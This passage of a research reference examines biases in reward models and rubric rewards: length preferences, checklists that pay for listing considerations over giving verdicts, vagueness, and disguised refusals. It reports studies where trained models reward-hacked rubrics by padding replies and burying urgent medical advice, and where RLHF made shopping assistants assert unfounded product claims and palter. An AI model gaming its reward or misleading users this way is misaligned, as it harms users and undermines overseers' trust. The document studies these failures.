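DeBERTa, an older model from the OpenAssistant project, shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it usually favored the correct one when that was more than twice as long. The other four models favor shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. With the AllenAI model, padding a correct solution made it lose to a wrong one in 25 more comparisons out of every 100.

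Some penalty for padding is reasonable, since a reader would also prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but a penalty that outweighs correctness is a fault. The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes, in which case some of the lower scores would be deserved. A solution stretched to 477 words is also an extreme case. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 ordinary attempts at each math problem, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and 0.03).

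The results are less clear for open-ended requests, which are closer to the coal question. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the four newer models' scores still correlated with length at 0.27 to 0.47. But those figures pool replies to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. Among replies to the same prompt, which are what training compares, the correlations for general requests ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The studies used different prompts and replies, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

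A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a length bias, because the bias can change direction. If a reward model favored 100-token answers over both 30-token and 500-token ones, the two effects could cancel. A penalty for length doesn't imply a preference for clear verdicts either. Fein and colleagues found that all five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two language models on 13,000 open-ended prompts using Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the table. They did not control length at first, and average output on their test sets grew by about 10% for both models, from 3,792 tokens to 4,207 for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash. WebGPT replies, by comparison, more than doubled in length in the 2023 study. A small increase is consistent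 with Skywork-Llama-8B's slight preference for length on general requests (a correlation of 0.13).

The extra tokens came with much higher scores for creative writing and difficult prompts, but both models got worse at following precise instructions. The token counts include the reasoning each model writes before its answer, so the answers themselves may have grown by more than 10%, by less, or not at all.

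## Why can a checklist reward pay more for naming considerations than for deciding?

A checklist reward can favor a survey of considerations over a decision because it usually adds up points for separate criteria, and the decision is only one of them. A reply that mentions more considerations can meet more criteria, but it also takes more words, so a checklist can favor longer replies even if it gives no credit for length itself. Developers adopted checklists partly to escape the biases of learned reward models, and checklists do let them see exactly which criteria a reply met.

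### How a rubric reward works

A rubric reward is a training score computed from a checklist of criteria, usually a different checklist for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rewards to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. A model judge then marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

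reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall, such as misinformation.

Additive aggregation lets points for easy criteria make up for a missed important one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. That worked better on the whole, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Sums and averages are still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

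### Nine considerations and one verdict

Suppose a developer writes ten equally weighted criteria for grading answers to the question of whether nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal. One criterion requires a verdict supported by evidence. The other nine each require the reply to mention a consideration: accidents, air pollution, mining, climate, gaps in the data, radioactive waste, transport, construction and differences between countries.

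The survey at the start of this reference covers five of the nine considerations. With four more bullet points, it would cover all nine and score 0.9, still without a verdict. A direct answer with two reasons might be "Coal is far deadlier, because its air pollution kills many people every year and nuclear accidents have killed far fewer." This answer scores 0.3 because it meets the verdict criterion and mentions two considerations, air pollution and accidents.

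Giving the verdict more weight than each consideration may not be enough for the direct answer to win. If the verdict counts as essential (1.0) and each consideration as optional (0.3), the survey still scores higher, 0.73 to 0.43. The direct answer wins only if the verdict has more than seven times the weight of each consideration.

The developer could also stop scoring the criteria separately. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes the plain sum for ignoring how criteria depend on each other. In the coal example, reasons are worth much less without a verdict to support. The developer could therefore put the verdict and its two reasons in a group worth 0.3, which a reply earns only by meeting all three criteria. The survey would get nothing for that group but would keep 0.7 for the other seven considerations, so it would still score higher than the direct answer. It would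 score lower only if any reply without a verdict got zero overall.

| How the points combine | Survey, no verdict | Direct answer | Survey plus verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Verdict grouped with its two reasons | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Verdict gates the whole score | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The best reply in every row is the survey with a verdict added, so even the plain sum gives a policy no reason to leave the verdict out. The sum does encourage a policy to neglect the verdict, because adding one to the survey gains only 0.1, compared with 0.3 with grouping and 1.0 with the gate. A wrong verdict also loses no points under the sum unless some criterion penalizes it. None of the three rules makes the reply shorter.

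In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gate that sets the reward to zero if a reply fails any criterion labelled essential. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar veto for replies that exploit the rubric. But a gate works only if the judge notices that the verdict is missing. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on 250 replies that reasoned about a question without stating a final answer, and it wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time. Their questions were about images and mostly had checkable answers. A missing verdict could be harder to spot in a reply that describes coal's pollution at length and implies a conclusion without stating it.

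### What happened when researchers trained on the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a September study of medical advice, has the best evidence on what additive aggregation does in training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical prompts with roughly 30 criteria each. They then tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and scored its replies for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which are the same kind of checklist as in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria held out from training, which check, for example, whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

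Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Replies grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When the researchers repeated the training, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps. Appropriateness also fell in a model twice the size, from 62.5 to 29.5.

The same model judge scored both measures, so a difference between judges can't explain the gap. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's replies, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons where each had a consistent preference.

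In one reply to an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or about 350 words. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion requires the reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without being so long or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking help. The other requires it to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation.

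### What each edit was worth

The researchers also measured the incentive directly, before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward, scored from 0 to 100, changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
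| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion required | +22.7 |

The increase for naming an item is coverage bias almost by definition, since the edit adds a mention and no analysis. Deleting the key recommendation changed the reward by no more than a harmless paraphrase did. The formula implies roughly this result, because with 30 equal criteria each one is worth about 3 points, so even a perfect judge would deduct very little for the missing recommendation. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its main advice and names one more item scores about 6 points higher than the original.

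*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the result to some points being easier to earn than others. A reminder to stay hydrated can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to produce. A policy that maximizes expected reward therefore earns the easy points first.

But the largest gain in the table came from adding relevant material, which earned three times as much as naming an item. A policy could therefore also raise its score with long replies that have real substance. The gain from naming an item also varied by rubric. It was 2.4 points for general dialogue and 1.3 for writing, too small to distinguish from zero. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a threshold energy, naming an item earned nothing.

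### Shorter answers and grouped criteria

If length itself were the problem, shorter answers should have fixed it. The researchers tested this and several other changes:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
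| Plain sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one of the 28 points of appropriateness lost in training. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates did not help. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered almost a third of the loss, even though the answers stayed long.

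This is good evidence that additive aggregation causes some of the harm, but weaker evidence that length causes none, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. With a strong KL penalty, answers returned to nearly their original length (4,100 characters) and appropriateness recovered to 49.3. But that model also lost most of its gain in coverage, so it may have learned very little.

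The researchers' method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The ProRubric model's reply to the message about the baby's fever was 5,277 characters long and met both physician criteria.

All-or-nothing groups do not seem essential. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3), and so did giving one overall score for the whole checklist. In all these versions, no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

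Even so, the best of them recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. One likely reason is that ProRubric still adds up points across groups. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups with these weights:

- recognizing a possible emergency: 59
- explaining the possible causes: 118
- describing the examination and tests: 36
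- communicating clearly: 20

A reply that never recommends urgent care fails the emergency group but can still earn 75% of the points. For the same reason, the coal survey keeps its lead after grouping.

Grouping also has drawbacks and limits outside medicine. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, which tests for broad coverage, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the plain sum (61.1 against 62.9). A model judge assigned all of these scores. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians, but the gap was wider on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57).

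### Are the rubrics missing penalties?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar reversal four months earlier and explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, using a training judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

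Replies had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. In their data, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something (presence criteria), and only 8.6% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content (absence criteria). They point out that a rubric writer can list the facts a reply should include but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across versions of the model answering the same prompt, longer replies met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length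 had no relationship with how many absence criteria they met.

Mahmoud and colleagues' data also fit the idea that a policy learns to earn the easy points first. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical reply, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while specific factual claims rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. But these are correlations from one training run per setting, and the researchers say the correlations don't establish a cause.

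Both explanations are probably right in part. Missing penalties can't explain why regrouping identical criteria helped. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding one criterion to the plain sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. The new criterion required the reply to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the user. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight and closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so we should expect some improvement. Adding it to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, about 60% of the way back to the untrained model's score.

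In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the problem using two measures from search engines. A coverage reward measures recall, the share of the desired content that a reply includes, but not precision, the share of the reply that is correct and needed. After training on coverage alone, their model's medical replies were nearly four times as long as the untrained model's and beat them in only 3.1% of comparisons. Adding two generic criteria, one of which ruled out padding, raised the win rate to 4.3%, perhaps because the many coverage criteria together easily outweighed them. Combining recall and precision in a single score raised the win rate to 68.0%, with replies of 3,533 characters.

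A precision term is a good remedy for padding, but it would not necessarily penalize an answer for lacking a verdict. Ryu and colleagues count a sentence as necessary if it contributes enough to the rubric's criteria, and under the invented coal rubric, every bullet point in the survey does. If all the survey's sentences count as correct and necessary, its combined score is 0.95, compared with 0.46 for the direct answer.

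### Does a rubric judge reward length itself?

Scores from a judge with a rubric can correlate strongly with length even if the judge doesn't reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six versions of two language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored almost the same on average (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks). At the highest effort setting, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and outscored Sonnet's 538-character answers.

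Lin concludes that length was a proxy for the number of criteria an answer covered. On the same question, an answer that covered more of the rubric was both longer and better, but a wordier style did not raise the score. This is consistent with the medical results, where cutting the length limit didn't help much because the reward still favored replies that covered more items, and covering more items takes more words.

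Lin also found that removing the detailed criteria from these rubrics but keeping the official answer left the judges' reliability unchanged (0.88 on a scale where 1 means that judges are interchangeable). Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.63 and raised scores. So these judges were mainly checking answers against a known solution, which is closer to requiring the right verdict than to adding up points for 30 mentions. If a judge had the official answer "coal, by a wide margin", the coal survey would presumably score poorly.

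But Lin's study covers only grading, with no model trained to raise the scores. The answers were also very short, and no human marker checked the grades. A judge whose scores are unaffected by wordiness in ordinary exam answers could still give high marks to a policy that has learned to mention everything on the checklist.

### From medical advice to disputed questions

The medical results apply to disputed questions only by analogy. The trained medical models may still have given the right advice, late and among a lot of other material, whereas a padded non-answer never gives it. The edit test shows that deleting the key recommendation barely lowers the score, but none of these studies counted how often training actually removed it. A judge might not notice the omission. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 17.9% of the cases where training judges gave credit that the panel unanimously rejected,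 the judge had inferred a claim that the reply never stated.

Medicine may also be an extreme case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares four areas on a common set of criteria, such as whether a reply addresses the main request first. Training on the plain sum lowered the score on these criteria by 28.9 points in medicine but only 7.1 in dialogue, which is probably closer to a conversation about energy policy. Most of the drop in dialogue came from redundant material, and both judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's replies, one only narrowly. In writing, the score rose by 16 points.

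The problem could also be worse for disputed questions than for medical ones. Physicians can often agree that a patient needs emergency care and write a criterion for it, but someone writing a rubric for a political or moral dispute may not know which verdict is right, or may not want to require one. If the rubric lists only considerations, a response that covers them all without reaching a verdict gets full marks, and no method of combining the criterion scores can penalize the missing verdict.

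## Do reward models and model judges prefer vague answers to specific ones?

In the best test of vagueness so far, four reward models chose a broad, vague reply over a more specific one about 61% of the time, while people usually chose the specific one. But the test covered only one subject, and other researchers have found judges that favor specific detail.

### One reply, rewritten twice

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of replies: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To separate them, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question and then rewrite its answer to exaggerate one feature.

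Rewriting can also change other things, such as how smooth the prose is. To control for this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated reply again to reduce the feature, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For length, lists and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about research in natural language processing (NLP) and generated 22 similar ones. They chose scientific questions because these need detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would clearly be a fault.

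Four reward models scored the pairs, and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the better reply in each. For comparison, three people judged each pair and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two measures over the N pairs for each feature:

skew = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

miscalibration = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m_N − h_N|) / N

Here m is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated reply and 0 otherwise, and h is the same for the human majority. Skew is how often the model prefers the exaggerated reply, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model that chose at random would have a miscalibration of about 50%, whatever people preferred.

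### People disliked vagueness more than the models did

| Feature exaggerated | Reward models chose that reply | People chose that reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 12% (estimate) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same |

The reward models' miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness, so they were slightly worse than chance at predicting which reply people preferred. For lists it was only about 15%, because people liked lists nearly as much as the models did. The model judges also chose vague replies more often than people did, and they differed from people most on vagueness and length.

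Bharadwaj and colleagues show how often people preferred the vague reply only as a bar on a chart, but their other results allow a rough estimate. When they retrained the reward models to penalize vagueness, the skew toward vague replies fell by 29.8 points and miscalibration fell by 22.7. Each time a model switches from the vague reply to the specific one, miscalibration falls if people preferred the specific reply and rises if they didn't. These figures imply that people preferred the specific reply in about 88% of the switches. If those pairs were typical, people chose the vague reply about 12% of the time. The same calculation comes within about five points of the published human rates for length and jargon.

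The reward models' own preference for vagueness is much less striking, because with 100 questions the 61% is uncertain by about ten points either way and barely distinguishable from an even split. It is safer to conclude that these models lack people's strong preference against vague replies. Skew also doesn't account for the size of the score gap, so it doesn't show how strongly training would push a policy towards vagueness.

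The human figures also warrant caution. Crowd workers judged most of the features, but three of the researchers labelled the vagueness pairs because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about and could probably tell which reply was meant to be vague. Their labels were at least relatively consistent. The published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on about 57% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for the crowd workers on length.

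In the length comparisons, people usually preferred the shorter version, unlike in most natural comparisons. People seem to like a reply less when a rewriter simply makes it longer.

### What made the vague replies attractive?

One of the questions was how NLP researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions, which a program asks when a request is ambiguous. The more specific reply, written in prose, mentions the language models BERT and GPT and explains that researchers can train such systems on dialogues containing ambiguities. The vague reply calls the subject "multifaceted" and goes through eight labelled topics, including data, evaluation, applications and ongoing challenges. It ends by saying that the exploration "continues to evolve". People preferred the specific reply, but the reward model preferred the vague one.

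The vague reply closely resembles the survey of coal and nuclear power. Both open by remarking on how broad or complex the subject is, use headings that would suit almost any topic, and end without concluding anything. The instruction to GPT-4o asked for a reply that would "seem broad in scope rather than deep in explanation of any single point", which comes close to describing the survey too.

However, the NLP question asked for an overview, so neither reply needed to give a verdict. The pair shows only which of two ways of describing a field the reward model preferred. We can't infer from it whether the model would prefer a survey of coal and nuclear power to an answer.

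The rewriting changed coverage as well as vagueness. The vague rewrite had to mention a wider range of aspects, while the other had to explain the most relevant aspect in more depth at roughly the same length. A reward model could therefore prefer the vague reply only because it mentioned more points. But length can't explain much of the preference, so the result is some evidence that reward models favor breadth itself.

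Formatting may also have contributed. In the example, only the vague reply has labelled topics, and these reward models usually chose the more structured reply. If many of the vague rewrites looked like this one, some of the apparent preference for vagueness was a preference for structure.

The specific replies may also have been flawed. GPT-4o wrote them from the vague versions, so it had to supply the missing details. If some details were wrong, a reward model could have been right to choose the vague reply, although the expert labellers would probably have noticed serious errors.

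The four reward models are not independent evidence either, because their developers trained them all on the same collection of preference pairs. That collection includes data from *OffsetBias* (2024), which aimed to make judges less susceptible to superficial features, including specific-sounding detail. Training on this data may have made the models penalize specifics too heavily. That wouldn't explain the results for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, though, unless their developers had made a similar correction.

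### Are vague claims harder to penalize?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that vague statements are harder to prove false. Raters would then penalize them less often, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to prefer them.

In the coal example, a rater can look up the claim that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour and may find it wrong. The survey's statement that "estimates of the death tolls vary" is safe whatever the true tolls are. The risk of an error grows with the number of specific claims. If a reply makes five, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A rater who marks down any reply with an error would penalize about two in five of these replies and hardly any vague ones, even though the specific replies are much more informative.

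This argument holds only if raters check the claims. If they don't, a wrong figure doesn't lower the score and may even make the reply look authoritative. Careful raters might also give credit for correct figures, which could outweigh the risk of an error. So vague answers should have the greatest advantage when a judge notices mistakes but gives little credit for information. The factual-accuracy reward that Eisenstein and colleagues used for summaries may have worked this way, since it led the policy to include fewer numbers.

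The preference data only weakly support the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply used a list, people chose that reply 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models could have learned from such patterns to score lists and jargon highly. But the correlation between vagueness and human preference was about the same in this sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the specific reply. If raters had been judging vague replies leniently, we would expect them to have chosen those replies more often in the training data.

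A better test would compare vague replies with specific ones whose claims are all correct, then add errors to the specific replies one at a time. If the explanation is right, the vague replies should start to outscore the specific ones only as the errors accumulate.

### Some judges prefer specific detail

Several researchers have described what looks like the opposite bias, a preference for specific answers. *OffsetBias* describes a "concreteness bias", in which judges tend to find a reply more credible when it has specific details, such as numbers, complex terms or citations of authoritative sources. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this bias and a bias towards confident answers over hedged ones in a benchmark built from controlled pairs.

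*BiasScope* (2026) used an automated search for biases and found a "specificity bias" in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model acting as a judge. The model tended to prefer specific information even when more general information was more relevant. It also favored detailed, comprehensive material that was irrelevant to the question, which is close to coverage bias.

These findings can be compatible with the preference for vague replies, because a judge might give credit both for figures and for covering many topics. The direct answer about coal would then benefit from its two death rates and the survey from its five headings, and the outcome would depend on which effect was stronger. A policy could get both kinds of credit by writing a survey with a precise number under each heading, which would no longer be vague but could still lack a verdict.

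### Vague language before and after training

A preference in a reward model matters to users only if training passes it on to the policy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for misleading language in models before and after RLHF. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They counted four forms of it:

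- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive-sounding text with no substance.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers and appeals to unnamed authorities, such as "many experts say", that avoid a firm statement.
- Paltering is the use of true statements to give a misleading impression.
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

The first two are forms of vagueness. A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked the replies for each form. Its instructions listed "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical weasel words, so it may have flagged some honest hedging.

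Liang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, along with versions they had already trained for immediate user satisfaction, on three sets of prompts. In Marketplace, a shopping assistant knows product details that the customer can't see. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as car salespeople and financial advisers. Political Neutrality covers political opinions, conspiracy theories and human rights.

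| Increase after RLHF (percentage points) | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Liang and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but their charts show shares of replies, so the figures are almost certainly percentage points.

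Vague language became more common on all three sets. On Marketplace, however, paltering and unverified claims increased more than vague language did, and the trained model was much less likely to leave a question open. When Llama-3-8b had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the untrained version gave a noncommittal answer 62.3% of the time and answered yes 20.9% of the time. After training, it gave a noncommittal answer 9.7% of the time and answered yes 84.5% of the time. Even when it had information that the feature was missing, it answered yes in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8% before training.

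Rewarding immediate satisfaction here mostly led the assistant to give unfounded verdicts rather than no verdict. One customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, but the product information did not specify whether the cheapest model had one. The untrained assistant said this was unclear, while the trained one said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the model's claims followed its own beliefs, using the formula:

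Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the user. An index near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model had not simply become confused about the products.

The trained model sometimes implied a yes through vague language. In one case, a customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, a feature that improves contrast. The product information did not specify HDR for any of them. The model replied that two were "likely" to have it and described their other features at length.

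The pattern was different on the political prompts, where weasel words increased the most and paltering the least, though the increases were much smaller than on Marketplace. This is only a guess, but noncommittal language may be the safer way to please users on political prompts because a model often can't tell which side of a dispute they are on, whereas a shopper who names a feature is hoping for a yes.

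Liang and colleagues tested five widely used models on political prompts, and weasel words were also the most common of the four forms there. On political opinion questions, the share of replies containing them ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not have versions of these models from before preference training, so they couldn't tell from these figures whether that training was responsible. The models are also very old now.

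### How reliable was the judge?

The model judge was least reliable for weasel words, one of the two forms that matter most here. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to look for the four forms in replies from 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each form in each reply. People barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

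The judge matched the human majority on weasel words in 25 of the 30 scenarios, but chance would have produced about 24 matches because people and the judge both gave most replies the same label. For empty rhetoric, it matched the majority in 21 scenarios, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Where at least 80% of people agreed, the judge always agreed with them.

In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's explanations before saying whether they agreed with it, and they agreed about weasel words 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the explanations probably influenced the participants' answers.

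Random labelling errors usually shrink the measured difference between two models, so they are unlikely to have caused the 26.8-point increase on Marketplace. A systematic error is more worrying, because if training made the model say "might" more often, the judge could have counted honest uncertainty as evasion.

### Changing only the verdict

None of these experiments changes only a reply's verdict. The closest large study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), asked 7,434 people to rate political replies, some balanced and others favoring one side. But a one-sided reply usually has different arguments as well as a different verdict, and the raters were people, not reward models.

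A small example in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the answer. The researchers asked for the capital of Italy and tracked a reward model's score as each reply unfolded. The reply "Rome" ended with the highest score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words, then rose sharply when the answer appeared. Adding the true statement that Rome is also known as the Eternal City lowered the final score.

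This reward model clearly scored responses higher for including the answer and lower for padding. But the question has a one-word answer that almost every language model can give, and a reward model might score a less familiar verdict, such as one on coal and nuclear power, very differently.

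## Does a disguised non-answer score better than a refusal or an admission of doubt?

People rate a disguised non-answer well above an open refusal, but reward models have often scored the refusal higher, at least for requests that might be harmful. Reward models also tend to penalize an admission of doubt, even when the answer is wrong.

### How people rated a hidden refusal

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five kinds of reply to each of 20 questions:

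- A direct refusal declines without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and never mentions refusing.
- Full compliance answers the question completely.

Partial compliance closely resembles a padded non-answer. The instructions to GPT-4o included a sample reply that would fit almost any question about chemistry. It described processes that "typically involve several chemical reactions", with outcomes that depend on "numerous environmental factors".

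The questions looked harmless, such as how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches, but someone could ask them for a bad reason. Each of the 480 participants, all in the United States, played someone with an assigned motive. For the vaccine question, this was either a medical student working on an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales, four of them full answers and one of each of the other four kinds, which gave 3,840 judgments in total.

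| Points below a full answer | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Seemed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 3.68 | 3.45 | 2.63 | 4.18 |
| Explained refusal | 3.08 | 2.68 | 1.10 | 3.39 |
| Redirection | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.77 | 3.13 |
| Partial compliance | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 1.34 |

Partial compliance lost less than half as many points as a direct refusal on every measure. The most worrying scores are for transparency, or how open the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose. Participants rated the deliberately vague replies about as highly on this measure as refusals that gave reasons. Many of them probably didn't notice that the chatbot was withholding information.

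This result also holds for participants with innocent motives, which are closer to those of someone asking about coal and nuclear power, so the malicious roles don't explain it. As estimated from the regression that Zheng and colleagues published, these participants rated the vague reply about 1.6 points less helpful than a full answer, and the direct refusal about 4.1 points less helpful.

People still liked the full answer best, so these ratings support only part of the hypothesis. Training on them would reward a policy for disguising a refusal, but not for withholding an answer it could give safely.

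The study may also overstate the appeal of disguised non-answers. Participants were playing a role and rated each reply immediately, so they never had to use the information. Someone who needed to light a fire would soon notice what the reply had left out. Zheng and colleagues also did not match the replies for length or content. A direct refusal might be only "I can't answer that", while even vague information about vaccines is somewhat useful to a person who knows nothing about them.

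### Reward models often ranked the disguise last

Zheng and colleagues then had six scorers rate the five kinds of reply. They call all six reward models, though one was GPT-4o acting as a judge. The replies were to 45 harmless-looking questions and 440 harmful-looking requests from the CASE-Bench collection. Each request came with no stated motive, an innocent one or a malicious one.

Partial compliance often ranked last among the four ways of not fully answering. When the motive was malicious, several scorers ranked direct refusal first.

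Raters' preference for disguised refusals was suspected to pass through the reward model to the policy, but it doesn't seem to reach the reward model reliably. People rated disguised refusals above open ones, while the tested reward models often did not. Training a policy directly on ratings like those of the 480 participants would therefore encourage disguised refusals, but training it on these reward models would often discourage them.

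One likely reason is that developers train reward models for safety on examples in which a clear refusal is the correct reply. The low scores for partial compliance may therefore be specific to dangerous requests and a poor guide to how the models score vague replies to other questions. A question about deaths from coal and nuclear power is not dangerous, so the same reward models might score a vague reply to it differently.

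Zheng and colleagues' results hint that people and reward models could disagree much less on ordinary questions, although the study's description of those results is not entirely consistent. They report that partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked refusal in all conditions. But they also report that, on the harmless-looking questions, most reward models switched from favoring full and partial compliance to favoring direct and explained refusals when the motive became malicious. If so, at least some of them must have scored partial compliance above an open refusal when the motive was innocent.

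Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found a similar disagreement in Chatbot Arena data. Two model judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than the site's users did.

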